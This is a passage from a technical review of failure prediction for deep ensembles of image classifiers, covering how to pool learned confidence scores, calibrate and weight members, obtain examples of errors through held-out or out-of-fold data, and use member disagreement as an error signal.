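A simple correction is to cap the mean at the ensemble's MCP, which the averaged TCP can never exceed. The split vote then scores 0.63 and the unanimous one stays at 0.82. Another option is to train a small model on held-out images to combine the mean with the ensemble's MCP.

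### Pooling the outputs

Another way to pool the outputs is to take their minimum, which gives the ensemble the score of its least trusted member. This suits a system where one very low score should stop a decision, but it is too strict for TCP estimates. If four members have a TCP of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.05, the averaged TCP is 0.77, so the ensemble is certainly right, but the minimum is 0.05.

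A third rule includes only the members that vote for the ensemble's answer. It suits estimates of whether a member is right, because a member that agrees with the ensemble is right exactly when the ensemble is. But the rule leaves out evidence from members that vote for another class. If such a member has probability *c* of being right, the ensemble's answer has probability at most 1 − *c* of being right, and exactly 1 − *c* when there are only two classes.

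The table compares these rules for three members and two classes. The ensemble predicts "dog" in every row, and the first column lists each member's estimated chance of being right.

| Votes and estimates | Mean | Minimum | Mean of members voting dog | Mean, with cat votes counted as 1 − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog 0.90, dog 0.90, dog 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| dog 0.90, dog 0.90, cat 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
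| dog 0.90, dog 0.90, cat 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The plain mean and the minimum both put the last two rows in the wrong order. They give a higher score when the vote for cat is more confident, even though such a vote is stronger evidence against dog. Ignoring the cat vote gives all three rows the same score. Only the last rule orders them sensibly, although it treats the members as equally informative and does not account for overlap in their evidence.

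With three or more classes, the ensemble's answer may not be any member's first choice. Two members with probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.50) average to (0.275, 0.45, 0.275), so the ensemble chooses class two, which neither member ranks first. A rule that averages confidence over only the members that agree with the ensemble then has nothing to average and needs a fallback, such as the ensemble's MCP.

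More robust averages may not help much. Rahaman and Thiery pooled the members' class probabilities with a median and with a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme predictions. Neither consistently improved on the ordinary mean. They did not pool learned confidence scores, but the same conflict between votes would arise with robust averages of those scores.

### How much averaging reduces noise

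Averaging also reduces random errors in the estimates. Suppose each of *M* estimates has error variance *v*, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of the mean adds up *M* variances of *v* and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of *rv*, and divides the total by *M*²:

variance of the mean = *v* (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*)

With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6*v*. Adding more members could never bring it below 0.5*v*, so five already provide four fifths of the possible reduction. With a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance only to 0.84*v*.

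To see how this might affect ranking, suppose the true scores of right and wrong predictions follow two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 2 apart. A perfect estimate of these scores would have an AUROC of 0.92. Adding independent normal errors with variance 1 to the scores lowers the AUROC to 0.84, and reducing the error variance to 0.6 raises it to 0.87.

The minimum is noisier than the mean. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5, the minimum of five equally confident estimates has a variance of about 0.72*v*. The minimum also falls further below the true score as members are added, so a threshold chosen for five members would be too strict for ten.

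The correlation for an actual set of confidence models is unknown, but it is probably high because the models train on the same images and labels, with few errors to learn from. *Multi-QuAD* (2024) describes confidence scores based on predicted probabilities, including TCP, as prone to overfitting noise in the training data. If a wrong label misleads all five models in the same way, averaging does not remove the mistake.

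Averaging the outputs of five small heads could also reduce noise, without a separate model for each member. The heads would have different random initializations, and each would receive every member's features. Their errors might be more strongly correlated than those of separate models, but each head would have information about conflicts between members.

### Encoder passes and training

When the encoders are frozen, the confidence models reuse features that the ensemble has already computed, so five members still need only five encoder passes per image. A ConfidNet head with 512 inputs and 400 units in each hidden layer has about 0.7 million weights, so five heads have about 3.4 million. A single head of the same depth and width that takes all 2,560 features as input has about 1.5 million.

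Fine-tuning gives each confidence model its own encoder, which raises the number of passes to ten. A fair test would compare the fine-tuned version with an ensemble of ten members and no confidence models, which also needs ten passes and may be more accurate.

Separate training has practical advantages. The five runs can take place in parallel, and replacing a member means retraining only its own confidence model.

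### Calibrating before or after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery compared calibrating each ensemble member with calibrating the ensemble as a whole. They trained ResNets on the full CIFAR-100 training set and fitted temperatures on held-out images. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Treatment | Individual networks | Their average |
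|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Each network scaled before averaging | 2.1 | 13.2 |
| Average scaled afterwards | – | 3.4 |

Calibrating each network before averaging made the individual networks much better calibrated but the ensemble much worse calibrated. The uncalibrated networks were overconfident, and averaging their predictions partly corrected this. Once each network was calibrated, averaging made the ensemble underconfident.

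Wu and Gales found a much smaller difference on the same dataset. For an ensemble of Wide ResNets, the calibration error was 3.22 points without scaling, 1.88 with scaling before averaging and 1.82 with scaling after averaging. The difference was probably small because they chose the members' temperatures to calibrate the ensemble rather than each member. Rahaman and Thiery also did this, with one temperature shared by all members. The best temperature left the individual networks slightly overconfident and their average nearly calibrated, and the method worked about as well as scaling after averaging. Fitting the temperatures to the ensemble's output therefore seems to matter more than whether scaling comes before or after averaging.

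The same applies to confidence models with right-or-wrong targets. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, the individual networks classified 70.8% of test images correctly and the ensemble 78.4%. If each confidence model were calibrated for its own member, the outputs would average about 0.71 over the test set, roughly 7.6 percentage points below the ensemble's accuracy. A curve fitted on held-out images could correct this by converting the pooled score into the ensemble's chance of being right. A curve that always rises would make thresholds easier to interpret but wouldn't change the ranking or the AUROC.

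A more flexible correction can change the ranking. Wu and Gales divided images into six groups by the ensemble's MCP and fitted a temperature for each group, which can move images from one group past those from another. Compared with a single temperature, this lowered calibration error for two of four network designs and raised it for the other two, but they did not measure failure prediction.

Another option is to learn the whole combination. In *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Schulze, Ebert and colleagues (2025) report that classifier ensembles with metamodels were better calibrated than ordinary ensembles and had far fewer parameters. Better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking of errors.

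### Weighting members by reliability

Equal weights make little sense when some members are much worse than others. Wu and Gales combined four network designs on CIFAR-100, each represented by an ensemble of ten networks, and chose the weights that maximized the likelihood of the correct classes. LeNet, with an accuracy of 49.2%, received a weight of 0.02, and Wide ResNet, with 83.5%, received 0.49. The combination reached an accuracy of 83.75%, and removing LeNet and the weaker of two DenseNets raised it to 83.86%. The members of a deep ensemble are about equally accurate, so giving each one a fixed weight should change little.

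Weights can also differ by class. *Achieving More with Less* (2024) learns them from the classifiers' confusion matrices, which record how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class. In the paper's example, one of three classifiers never learned to recognise the third class and another never learned the first. The method gives their unreliable votes little weight but still uses their votes on other classes.

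Per-member confidence models could weight each member differently for every image. In the closest tested method, the members differ in the kind of data they use instead of in their random starts. *Multimodal Dynamics* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) classified patients from three types of molecular data: messenger RNA, DNA methylation and microRNA. Each type has its own classifier and a small network that estimates that classifier's TCP. The method multiplies each type's features by this estimate, joins the results and passes them to a final classifier.

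The table shows how accuracy changed with this weighting alone, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Patients | Features joined without weights | Features weighted by estimated TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer subtype | 875 | 81.5% | 86.9% |
| Glioma grade | 510 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 351 | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| Kidney cancer type | 658 | 99.2% | 99.5% |

Estimated TCP can therefore be useful even with a few hundred patients. But some of the gain may come from training a separate classifier for each data type. Han and colleagues also did not measure whether the estimates predicted failures. All the parts train together, so the final classifier's loss can pull the estimates away from the actual TCPs. *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* (2026) avoids this by computing TCP directly from the training label, averaging it over ten dropout passes, and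 blocking gradients through it. This score requires a label, so it can't be computed for a new, unlabeled image.

*Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (2024) tested estimated TCPs on cases where two data sources led to different answers. Weighting the sources by these estimates gave the correct answer more often than the other fusion weights the paper compared. The benefit may be smaller for a deep ensemble. One data source can be clear when another is noisy, but the members of an ensemble all receive the same image, including any blur or noise in it.

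Simpler weighting rules do not need a confidence model. *Uncertainty-Based Ensemble Learning For Speech Classification* (2024) includes a rule that weights each member by the inverse of its normalised entropy. Members with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5 receive weights of 0.83 and 0.17, so an overconfident member can dominate the result. A learned confidence score could reduce that risk if it is low when the member is likely to be wrong.

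Reweighting the predictions can change the ensemble's answers, and with them the errors that the confidence score has to predict. TCP remains convenient in this case. If member *m* has weight *wₘ* and TCP *tₘ*, and the weights add up to one, the TCP of the weighted prediction is

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + … + *w_M t_M*

The same weights can therefore combine the existing TCP estimates without retraining any of the confidence models, even if the weights vary from image to image. A model that predicts whether the whole ensemble is right or wrong would need new labels for the images where the ensemble's answer changed.

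## Where the confidence model gets its examples of failure

A confidence model learns to recognize failure from images that the ensemble gets wrong, but the ensemble gets very few of its own training images wrong. An ensemble that is right on 99.9% of 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors to learn from. If the same ensemble is right on 95% of 5,000 images that no member trained on, it makes 250 errors.

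Ensembling worsens the shortage of failure examples. At the accuracies Rahaman and Thiery measured on CIFAR-100, a single network would make about 1,460 errors on 5,000 held-out images, while the ensemble would make about 1,080.

The close fit also means that the confidence targets barely vary. Suppose the 50 errors have a TCP of 0.05 and all the other training images have a TCP of 1. A confidence model that always outputs 1 then has a mean squared error of only 0.0009, so learning to find the errors would barely reduce it.

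DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, ran into a shortage of training errors with a network that learns its confidence score together with its class probabilities. Large networks often classified every image in a small training set correctly. Without errors to learn from, they began to give low confidence to easy images. Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, describes a different effect in ConfidNet, where rare errors cause the scores to lean towards those of correct predictions.

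### Training images or held-out images

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues tested training the confidence model on held-out images as a remedy. They withheld 10% of each training set from the classifier and trained ConfidNet either on those images or on the classifier's training images. The table gives AUPR-Error in percent, with MCP results from the same paper for comparison.

| Dataset | MCP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, held-out images |
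|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7 | 57.3 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 35.1 | 43.9 | 34.2 |
| SVHN | 48.2 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4 | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| CamVid | 48.5 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

Held-out images made ConfidNet worse on five of the six benchmarks. On both MNIST networks and on SVHN, it fell below MCP.

Corbière and colleagues attribute the drop to the number of errors. The MNIST classifiers were right on more than 97% of both the training and held-out images. The 6,000 held-out images therefore contained fewer than 180 errors, and the training set, which was nine times as large, probably contained more.

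CIFAR-100 is different because its classifier overfitted heavily, making about 2,000 errors on the 45,000 training images and 1,700 on the 5,000 held-out ones. The ConfidNet trained on held-out images led by 0.17 points, which is too small to be meaningful because ConfidNet's results on CIFAR-100 varied by more than half a point between runs in the later experiments. But it did as well with a ninth of the images, which suggests that a held-out image is more useful for training ConfidNet than a training image when the classifier overfits.

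A larger held-out set would contain more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier. Corbière and colleagues rejected this option because they wanted classifiers as accurate as those in competing work. They expect held-out training to help mainly when the classifier's accuracy is low or moderate. Corbière also reports, without figures, a slight drop when he trained KLoSNet, his confidence model for evidential networks, on held-out images, and he gives the same explanation.

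Errors on held-out images resemble those the system will make in use, while a training image that a network still gets wrong after hundreds of passes may well be mislabelled or very unusual. TCPs are also higher on training images than on new ones, which may partly explain why ConfidNet's scores on CIFAR-100 missed the actual accuracy by 15.6 percentage points on average in Corbière's thesis. MCP missed it by 22.4 points, and by 5.2 after temperature scaling. Scores that are all too high by a similar amount can still rank predictions well.

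### Giving errors more weight

Another remedy is to make each error count more in the loss. Corbière tried this in preliminary experiments with both squared error and binary cross-entropy. It did not improve the results, though again he gives no figures.

With right-or-wrong labels, there is a simple reason to expect little. If an ensemble is right on similar images with probability *r*, and each error counts *w* times as much as a correct prediction, the ideal output changes from *r* to

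*r* / (*r* + *w*(1 − *r*))

With a weight of 10, a chance of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a chance of 0.90 becomes 0.47. The scores are further apart, but their order is the same for any weight. Weighting can therefore improve the ranking only by improving training, and it adds no new examples of failure.

Training with Luo and colleagues' steep slope loss, which penalizes missed errors more heavily, worked much better on ImageNet than training with binary cross-entropy. The loss also has a different shape, so the gain may not come from the heavier penalty.

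Tsiligkaridis proposed a squared-error loss with two additions. The first is a weight on errors, but Tsiligkaridis set it to 1 in the reported experiments, so it had no effect. The second is a penalty for scores on the wrong side of a threshold slightly above 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes. On most of the datasets, an error scored above the threshold can add as much as 5 to the loss, while the squared error cannot exceed 1. The penalty also applies to correct predictions that score too low, but a confidence model that tends to give high scores incurs it mostly on errors, so the penalty acts much like a weight on errors.

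However, the penalty rises steeply at the threshold and is nearly flat elsewhere. An error scored at 0.9 incurs almost the full penalty, but lowering its score to 0.8 hardly reduces that penalty, so training does little to correct the worst mistakes.

On CIFAR-10, this method reached an AUPR-Error of 74.3%, against 71.6% for an ordinary TCP model. On CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, its AUROC was slightly lower, at 88.1% against 88.7%. These results can't show whether the new loss helped, because the two confidence models were applied to different classifiers. Tsiligkaridis paired the new loss with a classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and on CIFAR-10 MCP alone scored 61.5% with that classifier, compared with 52.0% with the ordinary one. Tsiligkaridis also tried weighted squared error and focal loss and reports that both did worse, but gives no figures.

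### Out-of-fold predictions for an ensemble

Out-of-fold training obtains realistic errors from the whole dataset. It splits the images into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with networks trained only on the other folds.

With five members, the version that takes the least compute would have each member leave out a different fifth of the data. Each image then has an out-of-fold prediction from only one member, so the ensemble has no out-of-fold average. Suppose that member gives an image a TCP of 0.4, while the other four, which trained on the image, give it 0.99. The average is 0.87, although all five might have given about 0.4 if none had trained on it.

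This arrangement does suit the design in which each member has its own confidence model. With 50,000 images, each confidence model can train on the 10,000 that its member did not train on.

A single confidence model could also use these predictions if its target is TCP. The averaged TCP is the mean of the members' TCPs, so a randomly chosen member's TCP equals it on average. The same output therefore minimizes expected squared error for both targets, although the single-member values are noisier. This does not work for right-or-wrong labels, because one member's chance of being right can differ from the ensemble's.

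A true out-of-fold average requires five members for each of the five folds, or 25 networks. The five networks trained without the first fold predict its 10,000 images, and the average of their predictions supplies the targets. The table compares the options, assuming 99.9% accuracy on training images and 95% on others. It also counts the networks in the deployed ensemble.

| Source of examples | Networks to train | Images with a realistic averaged target | Ensemble errors among them |
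|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5 | None | 50 errors on training images |
| Same 5,000 images held out from every member | 5 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Different fifth held out from each member | 5 | None | Unknown |
| Five members for each of five folds | 30 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The last option gives ten times as many errors as the held-out set but takes six times as much training. Its targets come from slightly weaker ensembles, because the 25 networks train on only 40,000 images each, while the deployed members train on all 50,000. The deployed ensemble would therefore avoid some of the 2,500 errors. With ten folds, each network would train on 45,000 images, but this would require 50 networks in addition to the deployed five.

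Out-of-fold training also restricts the confidence model's input. A confidence model trained on the 25 networks' features would not work on the deployed members' features, because the deployed members have different random initializations. Training it on the deployed members' features instead causes another mismatch, because those members trained on the same images and overfit them. Out-of-fold probabilities avoid both problems. The image can also be used as input, provided that the confidence model's encoder did not learn from the labels of the images used as examples.

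### Why learned inputs need nested splits

If the confidence model takes the ensemble's probabilities as input, testing it on the same folds as the ensemble can overstate its performance. Suppose the folds are A to E. The confidence model trains on the ensemble's probabilities for A to D and is tested on E. The probabilities for images in A came from an ensemble trained on B to E. Labels from E have therefore influenced the confidence model's training inputs, even though it did not train on any images from E.

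Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, dealt with this problem when predicting which regions of a street scene a segmentation network had labelled wrongly. A region counted as a failure if it didn't overlap any real object of the same class. They first fitted a simple failure predictor to measures such as a region's size, shape and class probabilities. They then tested whether a second model could improve on the first by using the first model's score along with these measures.

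For each test fold, they withheld the labels throughout and split the remaining images again. Each first-stage model scored only images it had not been trained on, and these scores became the second model's training inputs. A first-stage model trained on all the remaining images then scored the test fold. All regions of an image stayed in the same fold because regions from one scene are not independent examples.

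Giving the second model all 37 measures improved its predictions for all three segmentation networks. Log loss on the 90% of regions ranked best was 0.002 to 0.004 lower than when regions were ranked by the uncertainty of the first model's score, an improvement of at most about 1% on a loss of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The nesting is important because a small leak of labels could produce a gain of that size.

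Their results also suggest that out-of-fold scores predict performance on similar images well. For the three networks, the first model's AUROC was 81.1%, 83.0% and 83.6% on out-of-fold images, and 81.2%, 83.8% and 83.9% on new images from the same collection. On images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, it fell to between 74% and 79%.

Kang and colleagues kept their segmentation networks fixed and refitted only small failure predictors, which takes little compute. For a deep ensemble, the first-stage models are the ensembles themselves, and nesting requires training one for each group of three or four of the five folds. There are ten groups of three and five groups of four, so this takes 15 ensembles, or 75 networks, most of them trained on only 60% of the data. A separate test set that no network trained on makes this extra training unnecessary, because ordinary out-of-fold predictions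 are then enough to train the confidence model.

### Artificial errors

Corbière suggests creating errors instead of collecting them. One way is to use adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to an image that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The label is still known, so the perturbed image has a valid and usually low TCP. For an ensemble, the perturbation has to change the averaged prediction, because changing one member's prediction may not change the ensemble's. A confidence model might learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the features that make ordinary images difficult.

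He also proposes aggressive data augmentation, which alters or combines images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. A blended image has no single correct class, so TCP needs a new definition. One option is to weight the predicted probabilities of the two classes by their shares of the image. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, and the averaged prediction gives cat 0.80 and dog 0.15, the target is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.605. Blended images produce a wider range of targets than ordinary training images, but a low target may reflect only the blending, not a mistake by the ensemble.

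Corbière did not test these ideas on confidence models. The nearest evidence comes from *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which retrained the classifier itself. OpenMix adds a "reject" class and blends training images with outliers, images from none of the known classes. An image that is 70% ship and 30% outlier gets the label 0.7 ship and 0.3 reject. At test time, the classifier ignores the reject class and uses MCP as its confidence score. The table gives the AUROC of MCP in percent, first on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100.

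| Network | Ordinary training | Mixup | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.1 / 84.9 | 86.2 / 84.6 | 92.1 / 85.8 |
| Wide ResNet | 93.1 / 88.5 | 90.8 / 87.6 | 94.8 / 89.1 |
| DenseNet | 93.1 / 86.2 | 89.9 / 86.1 | 93.6 / 87.5 |

Plain Mixup made the ranking worse in every case, most clearly on CIFAR-10. It also made the classifiers more accurate, which can itself lower AUROC. The accuracy gain does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, because AURC, which normally improves with accuracy, got worse there as well.

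When Zhu and colleagues spread each blended image's label evenly over the known classes instead of using the reject class, the AUROC of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.1% to 87.1%. Keeping the reject class but using unblended outliers gave 91.2%.

Zhu and colleagues also report that OpenMix beats a TCP model on VGG-16, with an AUROC of 93.6% against 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% against 87.2% on CIFAR-100. They copied the TCP results from Corbière and colleagues, whose classifiers were less accurate, so the two methods' AUROCs were measured on different sets of errors. AURC minus E-AURC depends only on accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 it implies error rates of about 6% for OpenMix and 9% for the older classifier.

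One study used VGG-16 on the grounds that TCP models cannot be used when training accuracy is high. This claim is too strong, since TCP still varies a little among correct predictions. Corbière also used ConfidNet with evidential ResNet-18 classifiers and raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% with MCP to 90.7%, although he does not give the classifiers' training accuracy.

Applying OpenMix to an existing ensemble would require retraining every member, which would change the ensemble's answers. A confidence model could instead train on blended images while the ensemble stays fixed, but the proportions of the blend would need tuning. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, moving the blends closer to the training images first increased the benefit and then reduced it. Finding the right proportion for a confidence model would still require some real errors on held-out images.

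## What disagreement between members says about errors

Training a confidence model requires labelled examples of failure, which an ensemble rarely provides. Disagreement between members needs no labels or extra training, because the ensemble already computes every member's prediction. As a failure score, however, disagreement is imperfect. It misses errors on ambiguous images, where every member is equally unsure, and errors that all the members share.

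### Vote share, variance and mutual information

The simplest measure is the vote share, the fraction of members whose top class is the ensemble's answer. If four of five members vote for it, the vote share is 0.8. It doesn't account for how confident each member is.

Variance uses the members' probabilities. It takes the variance of the probabilities that the members give to each class and adds these up over the classes:

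variance = Σₖ (1/*M*) Σₘ (*pₘ*(*k*) − *p̄*(*k*))²

Mutual information uses entropy, which for a probability vector *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*(*k*) log *p*(*k*)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions:

mutual information = *H*(*p̄*) − (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*pₘ*)

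This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Fort and colleagues used to compare networks from separate runs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The table gives four examples with two members and two classes.

| Members | Average | Entropy of average | Mean entropy of members | Mutual information | Variance | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.32 | one each |
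| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | tied |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 | 0.045 | both class one |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 | 0 | both class one |

The members' average prediction is the same in the first two rows. If that average matches how often each class is correct, the ensemble is wrong on half of such images in both rows, yet mutual information is 0.368 in the first and 0 in the second. The second row could describe a smudged digit that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. A score based only on disagreement would rate this image as safe, while the ensemble's MCP and entropy are the same for both rows.

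Suppose class two is correct in the last row. Both members then make the same confident mistake. Disagreement is zero and MCP is high, so neither measure indicates the error.

Disagreement also overlaps with MCP. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so it must be low when that prediction is confident. With two classes and an MCP of 0.95, mutual information is at most 0.199 nats. Disagreement can improve on MCP only where it helps show that the averaged probabilities are wrong.

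Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, connect the variance to the Brier score. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so lower is better. For every image,

ensemble's Brier score = mean of members' Brier scores − variance

In the first row of the table, the members' scores are 0.02 and 1.62, whichever class is correct. Their mean is 0.82, the variance of the members' predictions is 0.32, and the ensemble's score is the difference, 0.50. Variance therefore measures how much averaging has already improved the score. If two images have the same mean Brier score across members, the ensemble does better on the one with more disagreement. Disagreement can still indicate errors, but only because members tend to disagree on images on which they individually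 score badly.

### Which uncertainty the members capture

Retraining a network with a different random seed or different training data can change its predictions. The members of a deep ensemble differ only in their seeds. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) estimated both effects by training ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data and splitting the total mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to randomness in training. Training randomness contributed the larger part. They offer this as an explanation for why deep ensembles work well even though their members all see the same data.

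They also derive what mutual information approaches as the training set grows. With two classes, it is approximately

*v* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the true probability of one class and *v* is the variance of the model's estimate of it. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 nats when *p* is 0.5 and 0.026 when *p* is 0.95. The same spread therefore counts about five times as much on a clear image as on an ambiguous one.

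The variance *v* is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With enough data, disagreement disappears, but the errors on ambiguous images remain. The derivation assumes that some setting of the model's weights gives exactly the true probabilities, so it excludes mistakes that every member makes because the network design can't represent the right answer.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

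If two networks are each wrong on 10% of images, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same image. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two networks disagree roughly as often as each of them is wrong. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the disagreement rate can be used to estimate the error rate on unlabelled images. Each row of the table shows averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

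| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The first two rows are the closest to a deep ensemble.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected rate at which two randomly chosen networks disagree equals the expected error rate of one, provided that the votes of all the networks the training procedure could produce are calibrated. The votes are calibrated if, among all images on which a fraction *q* of these networks vote for class *k*, class *k* is correct on a fraction *q*.

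The proof for two classes groups the images by vote share. In the group where 80% of networks vote cat and 20% vote dog, two random networks disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. By the calibration condition, 80% of these images show cats, and a random network gets each of those wrong with probability 0.2. The other 20% show dogs, and it gets each of those wrong with probability 0.8. Its error rate in the group is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For any vote share *q*, the disagreement and error rates are both 2*q*(1 − *q*). Every image belongs to one such group, so the two rates are also equal over the whole dataset.

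With more classes, if a network votes for class *k* with probability *qₖ*, two networks both vote for it with probability *qₖ*². Calibration means that class *k* is correct on a fraction *qₖ* of such images, so the chance that one network votes for class *k* and is correct is also *qₖ*² on average. Summed over the classes, networks therefore agree with each other as often as they agree with the labels. Jiang and colleagues also prove that this result only requires calibration with all the classes pooled, and that the gap between the two rates is at most the pooled calibration error. For networks with different starting weights, that error was 0.098 and the gap was 0.030.

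The equality holds for a dataset but not for a single image. In the 80/20 group, a random network has a 20% chance of being wrong if the image shows a cat and an 80% chance if it shows a dog, but the chance of disagreement is 32% either way. Jiang and colleagues cite Nakkiran and Bansal's finding that disagreement exceeds error on many images and falls below it on many others, and that the differences cancel out. Disagreement can therefore give a rough estimate of how many images in a dataset a network gets wrong, without identifying those images.

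The error rate in the theorem is also that of a typical member. In the 80/20 group, an ensemble that takes the majority vote always answers cat and is wrong on 20% of the images, although its members disagree on 32%.

Under the calibration condition, if every possible network votes for the same class on an image, that class must be correct, so shared mistakes violate the condition. When only the starting weights differed, disagreement was about three percentage points lower than the error rate, so the networks shared more mistakes than a calibrated ensemble would.

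### Kirsch and Gal's critique

*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) simplifies the proof and argues that the theorem depends less on disagreement than it seems to. The expected disagreement on an image is 1 − Σₖ *qₖ*². This equals the expected error rate if the correct labels followed the ensemble's vote shares *qₖ* and each answer were drawn at random from those shares. The same calculation works with the softmax probabilities of a single network, as Jiang and colleagues also note. In both cases, the result requires calibration, not separately trained members. Granese and colleagues turned the same sum of squares into a confidence score for single networks.

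Checking the calibration condition on new data requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption on images like those in the training set. Their results on unfamiliar images were mixed. They trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks that started from pretrained weights, disagreement was usually close to the error rate, but not when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

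Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration is worst where disagreement is high, which is where a warning matters most. They trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. As they gradually included images with more expected disagreement, calibration error rose on the CIFAR-10 test images and was higher still on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds images from ImageNet. The error rate still rose almost linearly with expected disagreement, so this relationship seems more dependable than the theorem's explanation for it. When expected disagreement is computed from averaged probabilities, it is also high for ambiguous images, so the result does not show that mutual information alone would predict errors.

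### Whether disagreement adds to the average's confidence

Some of the most careful tests on deep ensembles concern unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers. Researchers have often assumed that members agree on images like those in the training set and disagree on others, because training does not constrain their answers on unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. The unfamiliar images had the same classes as the training images but came from other collections or were artificially corrupted.

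Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members' average individual uncertainty was the same, the difference in variance shrank to a few percentage points or became too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the information in the disagreement was therefore already in the members' individual uncertainty.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network of similar overall performance. Ensembling and the larger network improved the Brier score on largely the same images. Disagreement may therefore partly mark images that a better network would handle well.

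Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. They tested how well several scores, including disagreement between the networks, separated images of those classes from images in nine other datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over all nine datasets and separately for two of them. Near-ImageNet contains classes that resemble the 200 training classes, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals.

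| Score | Average of nine | Near-ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 86.0 | 78.2 | 89.6 |
| Ensemble's MCP | 86.7 | 79.3 | 90.0 |
| Entropy of the average | 88.2 | 79.7 | 91.1 |
| Mean entropy of members | 88.1 | 79.8 | 91.7 |
| Mutual information | 83.5 | 77.9 | 82.0 |

Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, which takes a fifth of the compute. The entropy of the members' average prediction did well, but so did the mean of their individual entropies, which contains no information about disagreement. Xia and Bouganis explain that unfamiliar images usually make each member uncertain, which limits how much the members can disagree.

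Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, whose images come from unknown classes and were chosen because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members were individually more confident on these images, which left them more room to disagree. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for detecting confident mistakes that a single network's entropy cannot reveal, provided that the members don't all make the same mistake.

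These two studies used true deep ensembles, but failing on an image from an unknown class is different from misclassifying an ordinary image. Ambiguity is a common cause of errors on ordinary images, so a score that ignores it would probably do no better on them.

### Overlap between outlines in medical scans

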